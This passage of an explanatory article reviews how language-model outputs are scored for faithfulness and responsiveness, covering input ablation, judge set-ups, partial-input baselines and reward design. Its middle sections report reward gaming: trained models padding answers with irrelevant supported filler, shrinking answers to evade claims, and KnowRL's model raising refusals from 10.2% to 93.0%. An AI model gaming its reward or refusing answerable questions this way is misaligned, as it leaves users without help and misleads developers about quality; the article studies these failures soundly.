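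To estimate how common pollution is, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) as polluted, in 59 conversations. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

Long inputs can worsen a model's answers whatever they contain, so the team also replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or from computer code. GPT-5.2 then answered 96 of the flagged cases again, and the classifier found no pollution in any of the new answers. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length. Regenerating the same 96 answers with the original history would have been a useful control, since some of the flags would probably have disappeared on a second try.

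Removing input has also raised accuracy on tasks with a known right answer. On math problems that a user reveals bit by bit, removing the model's earlier replies recovered some of the accuracy it had lost by not getting the whole problem at once. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos, and deleting their earlier replies raised accuracy for all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points.

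### Some replies help and others hurt

These averages combine very different results. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models work on tasks that a simulated user revealed over several turns. They then replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

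Next, the team edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done clearly worse than when it got the whole task at once. For each edit, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages unchanged and let the model continue from there. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation improved the final score, 57.6% left it the same and 10.8% lowered it. At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations.

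The team had picked conversations that went badly, so rerunning them unchanged might also have raised their scores. To check this, they compared edited and unedited reruns of 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited reruns still scored higher, by 0.085 on average. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun and 35 did worse.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) offers an explanation of when deleting replies works. Some turns are self-contained because the user's messages hold everything the model needs. Others are *referential* and depend on something that exists only in an earlier reply, such as a draft the user wants to change. Deleting the replies worked well on self-contained tasks. But on a benchmark where models use tools to handle telecom support, it cut every model's success rate to 0%, because the tool results existed only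 in the deleted turns. A retrieval system that keeps its passages in those turns would also lose its evidence.

### What the scorer has to receive

Cutting part of the input can improve the answers, make no difference or ruin them, and a rise in one score doesn't show which has happened. The gain is real if a second measure, one that takes the removed material into account, does not fall. This means judging how well the answers fit the full history if history was cut, or how well the full evidence supports them if evidence was cut.

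In the earlier notation, let *y* be the answer written with the full input and *y*′ the answer written after the history *x* has lost some of its text. Both scores use the complete texts:

change in faithfulness = *A*(*y*′, *e*) − *A*(*y*, *e*)

change in fit = *S*(*y*′, *x*) − *S*(*y*, *x*)

A positive first line with a negative second line is a trade. If the second line is zero or positive, the system has improved.

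In the first version of Huang's study, from February 2026, the result depended on what the judge received. When the judge had the whole conversation, it rated answers from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B lower if past replies had been omitted from the models' input. When it had only the user's messages, it rated the answers of all four models higher with the same omission. The researchers had a good reason to try the second set-up, since long replies might distract the judge too. But they acknowledge that a judge without the replies may struggle with a message like "The second one is not working". Such a judge also can't detect what an answer lost when the replies were omitted.

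Whether a judge can see the source also affects how well it finds errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judge models look for errors in generated text, with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a judge that cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest didn't make up for the missing source.

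In one of their examples, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replies that it can't tell from the passages. A judge that wasn't shown the passages found nothing wrong with this answer in three runs. When the judge was given the passages, it pointed out that the first one gives a price range per square foot.

The evaluator should also decide in advance how large a drop still counts as "does not fall." A developer who accepted a drop of ten percentage points could lose 20 fitting answers in 200 and still report that nothing had changed. A large loss can also go undetected if the test is small.

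### An input-ablation test

A developer can test an existing system against the criterion with input ablation, which means running the same system with part of its input removed and comparing the scores.

1. **Fix the scorer's inputs.** The scorer gets the complete evidence and history in every run, whatever the system gets. The biomedical run without passages scored 0.978 because the scorer had lost the evidence too.
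2. **Run the full system twice.** The difference between two identical runs shows how much of any later change is noise. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their largest effects, only 43 kept the same direction in all three runs, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.
3. **Remove each input in turn.** Cutting whole sentences or turns avoids garbled text. It is worth running the history cut both with and without the user's latest message, since the studies that kept that message found much less harm.
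4. **Score faithfulness and fit on the same items.** This makes it possible to count which answers changed, as well as how the averages moved.
5. **Have people rate a sample,** without telling them which run each answer came from. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, even the choice of judge model affected which answers won on real conversations.
6. **Score some human-written answers.** If good human answers score worse than a system that recites its source, as they did with FaithDial's Critic, the score can't rank systems fairly.

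The test conversations must include some that depend on the history, unlike most of those in FaithDial.

The table shows how to interpret the two changes together. It applies if the scorers had the complete texts. A score "holds" if it changed by no more than the difference between the two full runs.

| Removed from the system's input | Faithfulness | Fit | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Rises | Falls | A trade, in which the system recites its evidence |
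| History | Rises | Holds or rises | A real gain, because the history contained errors or distractions |
| History | Holds | Holds | The system ignored the history, or these conversations didn't need it |
| Evidence | Falls | Holds or rises | A trade, in which the system fills the gaps from memory |
| Evidence | Holds or rises | Holds or rises | The missing text was irrelevant or misleading |
| Evidence | Holds or rises | Falls | The system may be refusing to answer |
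| Either | Falls | Falls | The system needed that input, or the cut garbled it |

The second-to-last row calls for a count of refusals, like those in *Not All Needles Are Found*, before anyone draws a conclusion.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer tests a museum chatbot on 200 conversations, first with the earlier turns in its input and then without them. Raters who see the full conversation decide whether each answer fits. The number of answers that fit falls from 150 to 118 when the earlier turns are removed.

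| | Fits without history | Doesn't fit without history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits with history** | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| **Doesn't fit with history** | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| **Total** | 118 | 82 | 200 |

The chatbot answered the same 200 conversations both times, so the developer can compare the answers in pairs. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 152 conversations in which the result stayed the same and looks only at the 48 in which it changed. If the history made no difference, about half of these should have changed in each direction. In fact, 40 went from fitting to not fitting and 8 went the other way:

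(40 − 8)² / (40 + 8) = 1,024 / 48 ≈ 21.3

If there were no real difference, this number would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time and 21.3 only a few times in a million, so the loss of fit is not noise.

Now suppose the number of faithful answers rose from 160 to 184, because 30 answers became faithful and 6 became unfaithful. The same formula gives 24² / 36 = 16, so this change isn't noise either. The chatbot became more faithful and less responsive, which is the first row of the table of readings. A developer who measured only faithfulness would have reported 24 more good answers and missed the drop in responsiveness.

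The formula is an approximation that works best when many results change. For smaller samples, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a variant, the mid-*p* test, which standard statistics software can calculate. Neither version corrects for raters' mistakes.

Reporting the two directions separately also helps. If 24 answers had stopped fitting and another 24 had started to, the total would be the same and McNemar's statistic would be zero, even though 48 visitors would have had a different experience. This happens with real data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared two methods for finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong. Each was right in 82 of 163 cases, but both were right in only 36.

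Li's whole-history edits helped overall, rescuing 303 answers, but they also spoiled 195 that were already right. McNemar's statistic for these counts is about 23.4, which somewhat overstates the certainty because the same tasks recur across the five models. A developer who applied the edit everywhere would have lost those 195 right answers in exchange for the overall gain.

### Partial-input baselines

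Entailment researchers have long used a similar method to test datasets. Each example is a labeled pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and no one should be able to pick the right label without reading the premise. To check this, researchers train a new model on the hypotheses alone and see how well it predicts the labels. Such a model is called a *partial-input baseline*.

Poliak and colleagues (2018) tried this on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset based on photo captions, it got 69.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to fit a given label, and their word choice often revealed the label.

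The model also got about 55% right on MNLI, where guessing gets about 35%. Chawla's team trained its attribution scorer on MNLI, so that scorer may have learned to judge some responses by their wording alone. A developer can check for this by pairing each response with the evidence from a different conversation. If the scores barely drop, the scorer is making little use of the evidence. To check a scorer that judges how well a response fits the conversation, the developer can swap the conversation history instead.

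A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) therefore changes part of the input to see whether a model trained on the full input responds. Xu and Gao did something similar with logs of AI agents. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 logs of one agent system, because of telltale wording. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, which was a separate giveaway.

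When the researchers added more reasoning after the error, judge models trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points of accuracy, while judges without that training lost at most nine. The trained judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which could not be detected from their near-perfect scores on the original logs.

It is just as easy to read too much into a failed baseline. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset with an obvious shortcut that no partial-input baseline could detect. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. A model given both sentences can get every answer right from the code words alone, even though a model given only one sentence can do no better than guess.

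They found a milder version of this in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of each premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For instance, it correctly predicted a contradiction from just "camera" and "The young boy is crying". A human reader could infer almost nothing from "camera", but many of the training captions that mention a camera describe a smiling child.

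The most important shortcut for a faithfulness score, word overlap between the response and the evidence, is of this hidden kind. Overlap depends on both texts, so a scorer that rewards copying would easily pass the swapped-evidence check. Its scores would collapse with the wrong evidence, as they should, but it would still rank the copied museum sentence above the good answer. Detecting this preference for copying requires scoring the copy baseline and the human-written answers side by side.

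## What happens when a system is tuned or trained to raise one score

Developers also use automatic scores to improve their systems, by scoring many outputs and adjusting the system to produce more like the highest-scoring ones. If copying the evidence raises the score, this process can teach the system to copy, even though it always has the full evidence and conversation.

### Editing the plan for a reply

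Chawla and colleagues found that attribution and specificity trade off, then tried to raise both at once. In their system, PLEDGE (short for "plan, edit, generate"), T5 drafts a plan for the reply from the conversation and the evidence. A separate model edits the plan, and T5 writes the reply from the edited version.

Some of the plans were lists of keywords. Others, called structural plans, were lists of settings, such as whether the reply uses the first person, how closely its words match the evidence, and whether the evidence entails it. The team gave each human-written reply a combined score for attribution and specificity, then trained the editor on the plans behind the top 30% and the bottom 30%. At each step, the editor replaced the part of the plan that most needed to change for the plan to resemble the high-scoring ones. The team ran up to nine edits per plan, and the gains leveled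 off after about six.

For structural plans, the scores changed as follows. The combined figures are harmonic means, which are low if either score is low.

| | Attribution | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, no edits | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.466 |
| Automatic, nine edits | 0.802 | 0.353 | 0.490 |
| Human ratings, no edits | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.787 |
| Human ratings, nine edits | 0.870 | 0.719 | 0.787 |

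On the automatic scores, attribution rose a lot, specificity fell by less, and the total improved slightly. Human raters saw smaller changes in the same directions, and these canceled out. The changes in human ratings may be due to chance, since similar ratings in the study had a standard error of about 0.02. With keyword plans, the combined automatic score rose from 0.455 to 0.479, while the combined human rating fell from 0.822 to 0.811. The editing gained very little even on the automatic scores it was meant to raise, since T5 without any plan scored 0.481.

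In one example, a user asks whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts, but the evidence is about how long iguanas grow. With the unedited plan, T5 replied that it wasn't sure but did know iguanas range in length. The editor then changed the plan from a personal to an objective voice, from "not entailed" to "entailed", and from low to high similarity with the evidence. The new reply was "yes they can range in length, including their tail".

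Chawla's team preferred the original reply, in which the speaker at least admits to not knowing. The edited reply opens with a "yes" that seems to be about teeth. But it is shorter and closer to the evidence, so it probably scores higher on attribution, and possibly on specificity too, because of DialoGPT's bias toward short, bland phrases. Structural plans make this easy because one of their settings is the output of an entailment classifier, which lets the editor target a high attribution score almost directly.

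### Rewarding precision

Reinforcement learning optimizes for a score much more strongly than a few edits to a plan do. A model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a number called the reward. Training then changes the model's weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. This process is repeated over thousands of questions.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce made-up claims in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The model answers without supplied evidence. The reward program splits each answer into claims and checks whether web search results support each one. It therefore measures factuality, not faithfulness to a given source, but the basic score is the share of supported claims, as in RAGAS.

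The score has the same weakness, which Chen and colleagues saw in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then offered to explain immigration law instead and listed many correct facts about it.

To prevent this, the team built a reward with three terms:

*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

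- *F* / (*T* + 1) is factual precision, with 1 added so that the program never divides by zero. This also favors longer answers. One supported claim out of one earns 0.5, while 50 out of 50 earn 0.98.
- *λ* log(1 + *F*) rewards detail. Because of the logarithm, each further claim adds less than the one before.
- *μW* rewards relevance and general quality. The team set *μ* to 0.1 when it used this term.

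The researchers trained a model on each of several combinations. They then had GPT-4o compare its answers with the untrained model's for helpfulness, so a win rate below 50% means that training made the answers worse overall. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
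| Precision and light detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and light detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, relevance and heavy detail (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate and more detailed, but the added facts were less relevant to the question. Rewarding precision and detail together gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge.

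Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate above half. But a heavy reward for detail brought the problem back. With *λ* at 0.1, tripling the number of supported claims adds about 0.11 to the reward, while winning the comparison adds 0.1, so a model can pad its answer, lose the comparison and still earn a slightly higher reward.

The problem also appeared without reinforcement learning, when the team trained a model on pairs of answers chosen so that one was much more precise than the other. This model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the one rewarded for precision and relevance, but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

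GPT-4o was not the judge used in training, so the higher win rates are probably not just a result of the model exploiting the training judge's quirks. But the study has no human ratings, which the researchers considered too expensive for long answers.

### Filler in long answers

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same Llama model with each of five published methods for improving factuality, including Chen's. They called supported claims that don't address the prompt "filler." Every method that produced long answers produced filler in about two fifths of them, and the reward from Chen's study rose with the amount of filler.

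For example, one prompt was for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The response stated that the model had no information about him, explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and listed a few famous ones. It scored 0.93 for precision, where the maximum is just under 1, and zero for relevance. For a prompt about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

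Both answers come from a first run in which Amatya's team left out the relevance term. A rerun with it gave almost the same results. On average, the term contributed about 0.03 to a total reward of about 0.3, so it had little influence on training.

These results show that filler earns a reward, but not that training increased the amount of filler. The untrained model also produced it, and on biographies, discarding irrelevant claims lowered that model's precision from 0.351 to 0.283, a bigger drop than for the version trained with Chen's method (0.342 to 0.301). On more general questions, the trained version had the bigger drop. The count of filler may also be too high, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and in a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, their shared verdict matched only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

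The retraining also used only about 11% of the published number of steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Amatya and colleagues found no substantial improvement in factuality from any of the five methods, but for Chen's method this may be because they didn't train for long enough.

### Rewards for saying less

A system can also raise its precision by making fewer claims. FAITH, one of the five methods, cut the average biography from 274 words to three. It had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer. On the general questions, it scored 0.101 when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when the researchers left those answers out.

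FAITH's reward can give full credit to a fragment of the reference answer, but this probably isn't the main reason the model's answers are short. Amatya and colleagues found that the answers were already three words long before reinforcement learning began, because an earlier training stage had used short quiz answers.

KnowRL, another of the five, uses a reward that can favor refusals. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. Declining therefore scores higher on this part of the reward whenever *p* is below two thirds.

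KnowRL reports raising accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya's team tested the released model on 500 of the questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. However, this accuracy figure counts only the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) encountered evasive, overly brief answers in a setting closer to grounded generation (*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*). Some of their training questions came with a long document, and a judge model checked each claim in the answer against it. The reward was 1 if the document supported every claim and 0 otherwise. The judge could deduct up to 0.2 each for formatting errors and for too little information.

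They tested the result on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions about supplied documents. For MiMo-7B, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, the share of fully supported answers rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Some of this is a real improvement, because the share of individual claims with support also rose, from 85.2% to 95.4%. But the average answer lost about 6.2 supported claims along with 1.8 unsupported ones, and they don't report how many of those supported claims the user needed.

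An all-or-nothing reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims is fully supported 49% of the time, and one with 6 claims is fully supported 74% of the time. Even if the short answer gets the full 0.2 penalty for being uninformative and the long one gets none, the short answer's average reward is 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the long one.

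This may also explain why Chen's precision reward had the opposite effect on length. *F* / (*T* + 1) gives partial credit, and when two answers have the same precision, it scores the longer one higher. Rewarding support can therefore lead to padding or evasion, depending on the formula.

Wang's team tried two other ways to keep the answers informative. One gave a bonus if a judge model rated the answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely raised the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original answers contained so many made-up claims that the judge model rated the shorter ones higher anyway. The other penalized answers that made fewer claims than the original model's. This made the answers longer, but they were less accurate than those from any other version tested.

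### Rewarding coverage alone

Rewarding only coverage (the share of the important facts that a response states correctly) may make answers less evasive, but it causes the opposite failure. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. The usual reward for this kind of training is the weighted share of those points that the answer satisfies.

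The team split each answer into roughly sentence-length units and measured precision as the share that were necessary and factually correct. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and compared them with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Relative length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

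The model rewarded for coverage alone covered more of the points, but its answers were almost four times as long, and only about a quarter of their content was both correct and needed. The museum visitor would get a page that mentions the free entry and the Monday closure somewhere among details about the museum's history, café and parking, some of them wrong.

The lists encourage this. About 90% of their points cover what the answer should include, and fewer than 9% cover what it should leave out. With the coverage reward, the model satisfied more of the points about what to include (35.3%, up from 20.3%) and slightly fewer of those about what to leave out (37.2%, down from 40.4%).

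Adding two general points to each list, one for necessary content and one for correct content, barely helped. The win rate was 4.3%, probably because the many other points on the list outweighed the two new ones. The reward that worked gave precision its own score and combined it with coverage using a harmonic mean, so a high value of one could not make up for a very low value of the other.

These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A model trained with one variant of the precision reward won 20.7% of comparisons under the main prompt and 88.6% under another. The model trained with the reward in the last row of the table won 68.0% and 84.8%, so its advantage over the untrained model is fairly reliable. Ryu and colleagues didn't report results for the coverage-only model under the second prompt, so its 3.1% win rate could be partly due to the choice of prompt. The fall in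 precision, however, was graded separately.

### Whether the trade-off can be avoided

A single reply can be both faithful and responsive, as the good answer to the museum visitor shows. It is less clear whether a developer can make a real system better at both. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, claim to have done this with CoDe ("collaborative decoding"), a method that changes how the model picks each word and requires no training.

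For every word, the model makes two predictions, one from the conversation and the evidence, and one from the conversation alone. CoDe mixes them:

score of a word = *α* × (its score with the evidence) + (1 − *α*) × (its score without the evidence)

The weight *α* changes from word to word. With the researchers' settings, it is 0.75 when the two predictions are identical. It rises when they disagree or when the prediction without the evidence is less confident than the one with it. In a reply to the museum visitor, both predictions might allow "What a lovely plan!", so the conversation can shape the opening. After "Entry is", the prediction with the evidence strongly favors "free", while the other is made without price information, so the evidence gets more weight.

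The method then reranks the four highest-scoring candidates. The mixed probability makes up 40% of the new score. The rest depends on how similar the candidate is to words in the evidence and how strongly the model attends to the evidence when producing the candidate.

Yang and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other ways of choosing words. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B on FaithDial, where higher is better in every column:

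| Method | Variety of wording | Similarity to conversation | Use of evidence without copying | Judged faithful | Similarity to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 86.9 | 60.9 |
| Random choice among 50 likely words | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 | 75.3 | 56.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 90.4 | 67.0 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 | 67.0 |

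The first three methods show a trade-off between faithfulness and lively, original wording. Random choice gives livelier but less faithful replies. Context-aware decoding exaggerates the difference that the evidence makes, much as PMI-Faith does, and its replies are faithful but copy more. CoDe matches context-aware decoding on faithfulness without this trade-off. Compared with always picking the most likely word, CoDe scores better or about the same in every column.

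The advantage is smaller on stronger models. On Qwen-2.5-14B, 92.6% of replies were judged faithful with CoDe, up from 91.9% when the model simply picked the most likely word, and similarity to the conversation stayed at 53.6. On Mistral-7B, CoDe copied more than picking the most likely word did.

Some of the measures are also weak evidence for the claim. "Similarity to conversation" compares the overall meaning of the reply and the conversation, so a reply can score well by staying on the topic of museums without answering the question. "Similarity to evidence" is close to what CoDe's second ranking directly rewards, so a high score is unsurprising.

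The human ratings are therefore more convincing. Five annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial conversations and preferred CoDe for faithfulness over every other method compared. They chose CoDe 1.5 times as often as the likeliest-word method for naturalness and 1.25 times as often for creativity. They also chose it 5.5 times as often as context-aware decoding for creativity. But they did not separately rate whether a reply answered the user.

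CoDe also has this trade-off. Removing its second ranking raised the score for using evidence without copying from 29.9 to 33.9 and similarity to the conversation from 57.6 to 58.0, but lowered the share of replies judged faithful from 90.8% to 85.5%. CoDe seems to offer better compromises than the older methods, at least on smaller models, but a developer still has to choose among them.

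## Combining scores, measuring coverage and checking eligibility

A developer choosing between a more faithful system and a more responsive one needs a way to compare them. Researchers have tried averaging the faithfulness and responsiveness scores, measuring how many of the important facts a response covers, and disqualifying responses that don't address the request. Each method prevents some of the easy ways to raise a faithfulness score, but not others.

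### Averaging attribution and specificity

Chawla and colleagues compared several systems on the scale that runs between their two extremes, copying the evidence and chatting without it. Besides T5, they tested E2E, an early model from Dinan's team, and Dodeca, another older dialogue model. They also tested ControlCodes, a T5 that Rashkin and colleagues had trained to stick to its evidence. The team reported harmonic means, and the arithmetic means here are calculated from the same figures:

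| System | Attribution | Specificity | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlCodes | 0.862 | 0.297 | 0.580 | 0.442 |
| T5 | 0.639 | 0.385 | 0.512 | 0.481 |
| Copy baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| DialoGPT without the evidence | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Dodeca | 0.656 | 0.338 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| E2E | 0.183 | 0.500 | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Human wizards | 0.189 | 0.297 | 0.243 | 0.231 |

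The arithmetic mean is a poor way to combine the scores, because a perfect score on one quality makes up for a zero on the other. Copying the evidence word for word gets a slightly higher mean than Dodeca, even though Dodeca's replies are meant to be conversational. ControlCodes has the highest mean by a wide margin because of its attribution score.

The harmonic mean is stricter:

*H* = 2*AS* / (*A* + *S*)

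*H* is zero if either score is zero. Ranking the systems by *H* moves the copy baseline to last place and T5 ahead of ControlCodes, because T5's two scores are closer together.

But T5's lead depends on how the team scaled the scores. A specificity of 1 means that DialoGPT assigns a reply the same probability as the one it would have generated itself. That is a very high bar, since replies are being compared with DialoGPT's own output. If the team had instead placed the 1 halfway between the copy baseline and DialoGPT's reply, every specificity value would double, and ControlCodes would score 0.703 to T5's 0.698. Multiplying specificity by about 1.9 is enough to reverse their order.

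The geometric mean, √(*AS*), avoids this problem because doubling one column raises every system's result by the same proportion. It also gives copying a score of zero. However, it puts ControlCodes (0.506) ahead of T5 (0.496), so the choice of mean matters as much as the choice of scale.

A system could also beat every other system in the table on the harmonic mean by tossing a coin in each conversation to decide whether to copy the evidence or give DialoGPT's reply, which is written without the evidence. Its two average scores would each be about 0.5, and so would their harmonic mean. That is higher than T5's 0.481 and the best plan-editing system's 0.490, although hardly any of the system's responses would be both faithful and responsive.

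The trick works because Chawla's team computed the harmonic mean from each system's average scores. Computing it for each response and averaging afterwards should give the coin-tosser a much lower result. (Scores for single responses can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the evaluator would have to cap them.)

No average can repair the scores that go into it. The human wizards' harmonic mean is less than half of T5's. The human ratings put the systems much closer together:

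| System | Attribution (human) | Specificity (human) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.880 | 0.761 | 0.816 |
| Dodeca | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.809 |
| ControlCodes | 0.907 | 0.718 | 0.802 |

The harmonic mean gives the same order as it did with the automatic scores, which is mildly reassuring. But T5's lead over ControlCodes shrinks from 0.039 to 0.014, and each rating has a standard error of about 0.02, so the order could easily be due to chance.

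### Measuring coverage

A reply can fit the conversation and still leave out something the user needed. Measuring coverage reveals the omission only if the evaluator has a list of the facts that mattered, and most documents don't have one.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by using Formula 1 races, whose timing data is detailed enough for a program to produce the list. A model receives a record of pit stops, tires and gaps between cars, and has to explain a decision. In one common type of question, a driver tries to get ahead of a rival by stopping for fresh tires first. The facts that matter are the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether it worked, and how much time it gained.

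Six general-purpose models answered a sample of 207 questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from each answer, and a program checked them against the race data. Precision is the familiar share of claims with support, and recall is coverage. Santillana combined them into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean (the name has nothing to do with the sport). The Portuguese results show the largest contrast:

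| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Santillana emphasizes that Grok 4.3 was the most precise model but covered less than half of the facts and came last by F1. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Grok led GPT-5.5 in precision by only 0.001, while the sampling error on roughly 900 claims is at least 0.01. The scoring isn't exact enough to support such a small difference either. In a separate check on English answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 0.901, compared with 0.824 in the main English results.

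In English, Grok had the highest F1 of the six models, 0.858, and the second-highest precision. But the hosting platform's content filter blocked 71 of the English questions for Grok and DeepSeek, about a third of the sample, so the models were not all answering the same questions.

Claude's Portuguese results show this better. Its precision was the lowest of any model, by 0.035, but its recall was the highest, by a third of the list. Ranking the models by precision would therefore have put the most informative one last.

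Santillana tested whether the models would cover more if the prompt asked for every fact the data could support. The test was in English and included every model except Claude. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and rose for only two of the five models. Most of the drop came from Grok, which went from 0.84 to 0.27. The average for the other four fell only slightly, from about 0.55 to 0.52.

Grok stated a third as many facts when asked for all of them, which is odd and may be due to the scoring. Santillana reports that failed claim extractions could count as zero coverage without any warning, and that this reversed one of the study's rankings until a rescoring fixed it. The test does show that asking for completeness is not a reliable remedy, but Grok's drop needs to be checked before anyone draws conclusions about Grok.

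The study repeated the comparison with weather forecasts, where each record contains only a few facts, such as temperature, wind and chance of rain. Grok was the most precise model in all three languages and covered about half of the facts in each. In English, the least precise model, DeepSeek, had the best F1. But in Portuguese, DeepSeek was the least precise and the least complete, so low precision does not indicate good coverage.

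Measuring coverage blocks the easiest way to get a high score, which is to say very little. "The museum was founded in 1902" has perfect precision, but it states neither of the two facts the visitor needs. "Entry is free for under-18s" states one of them, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

Text that copies the source can still score well. The copied museum sentence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1, because it contains both facts and nothing false. A similar problem arose when Santillana fine-tuned small models on template answers that state the key facts. Llama-3.2-1B reached an F1 of 0.981 in English and beat all six general-purpose models. It may have learned to explain races, but it could have earned the same score by filling in the template, as Santillana acknowledges. Ryu's stricter definition of precision would partly prevent this, because it gives no credit for unnecessary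 content.

Unsupported claims also go undetected when they fall outside the checker's categories. In one case, a model named a driver's protected teammate as "Verstappen" and added that the move had affected the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the checker had no category for such claims, so the answer got a perfect precision score.

### Disqualifying responses that don't address the request

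Few documents come with a complete list of facts. An eligibility check is less demanding, requiring only that a response make a reasonable attempt at the request before its faithfulness counts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's benchmark of questions about supplied documents, which includes such a check. The benchmark has 1,719 tasks, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). A system instruction tells the model to rely only on that document.

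Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) grade each response in two phases:

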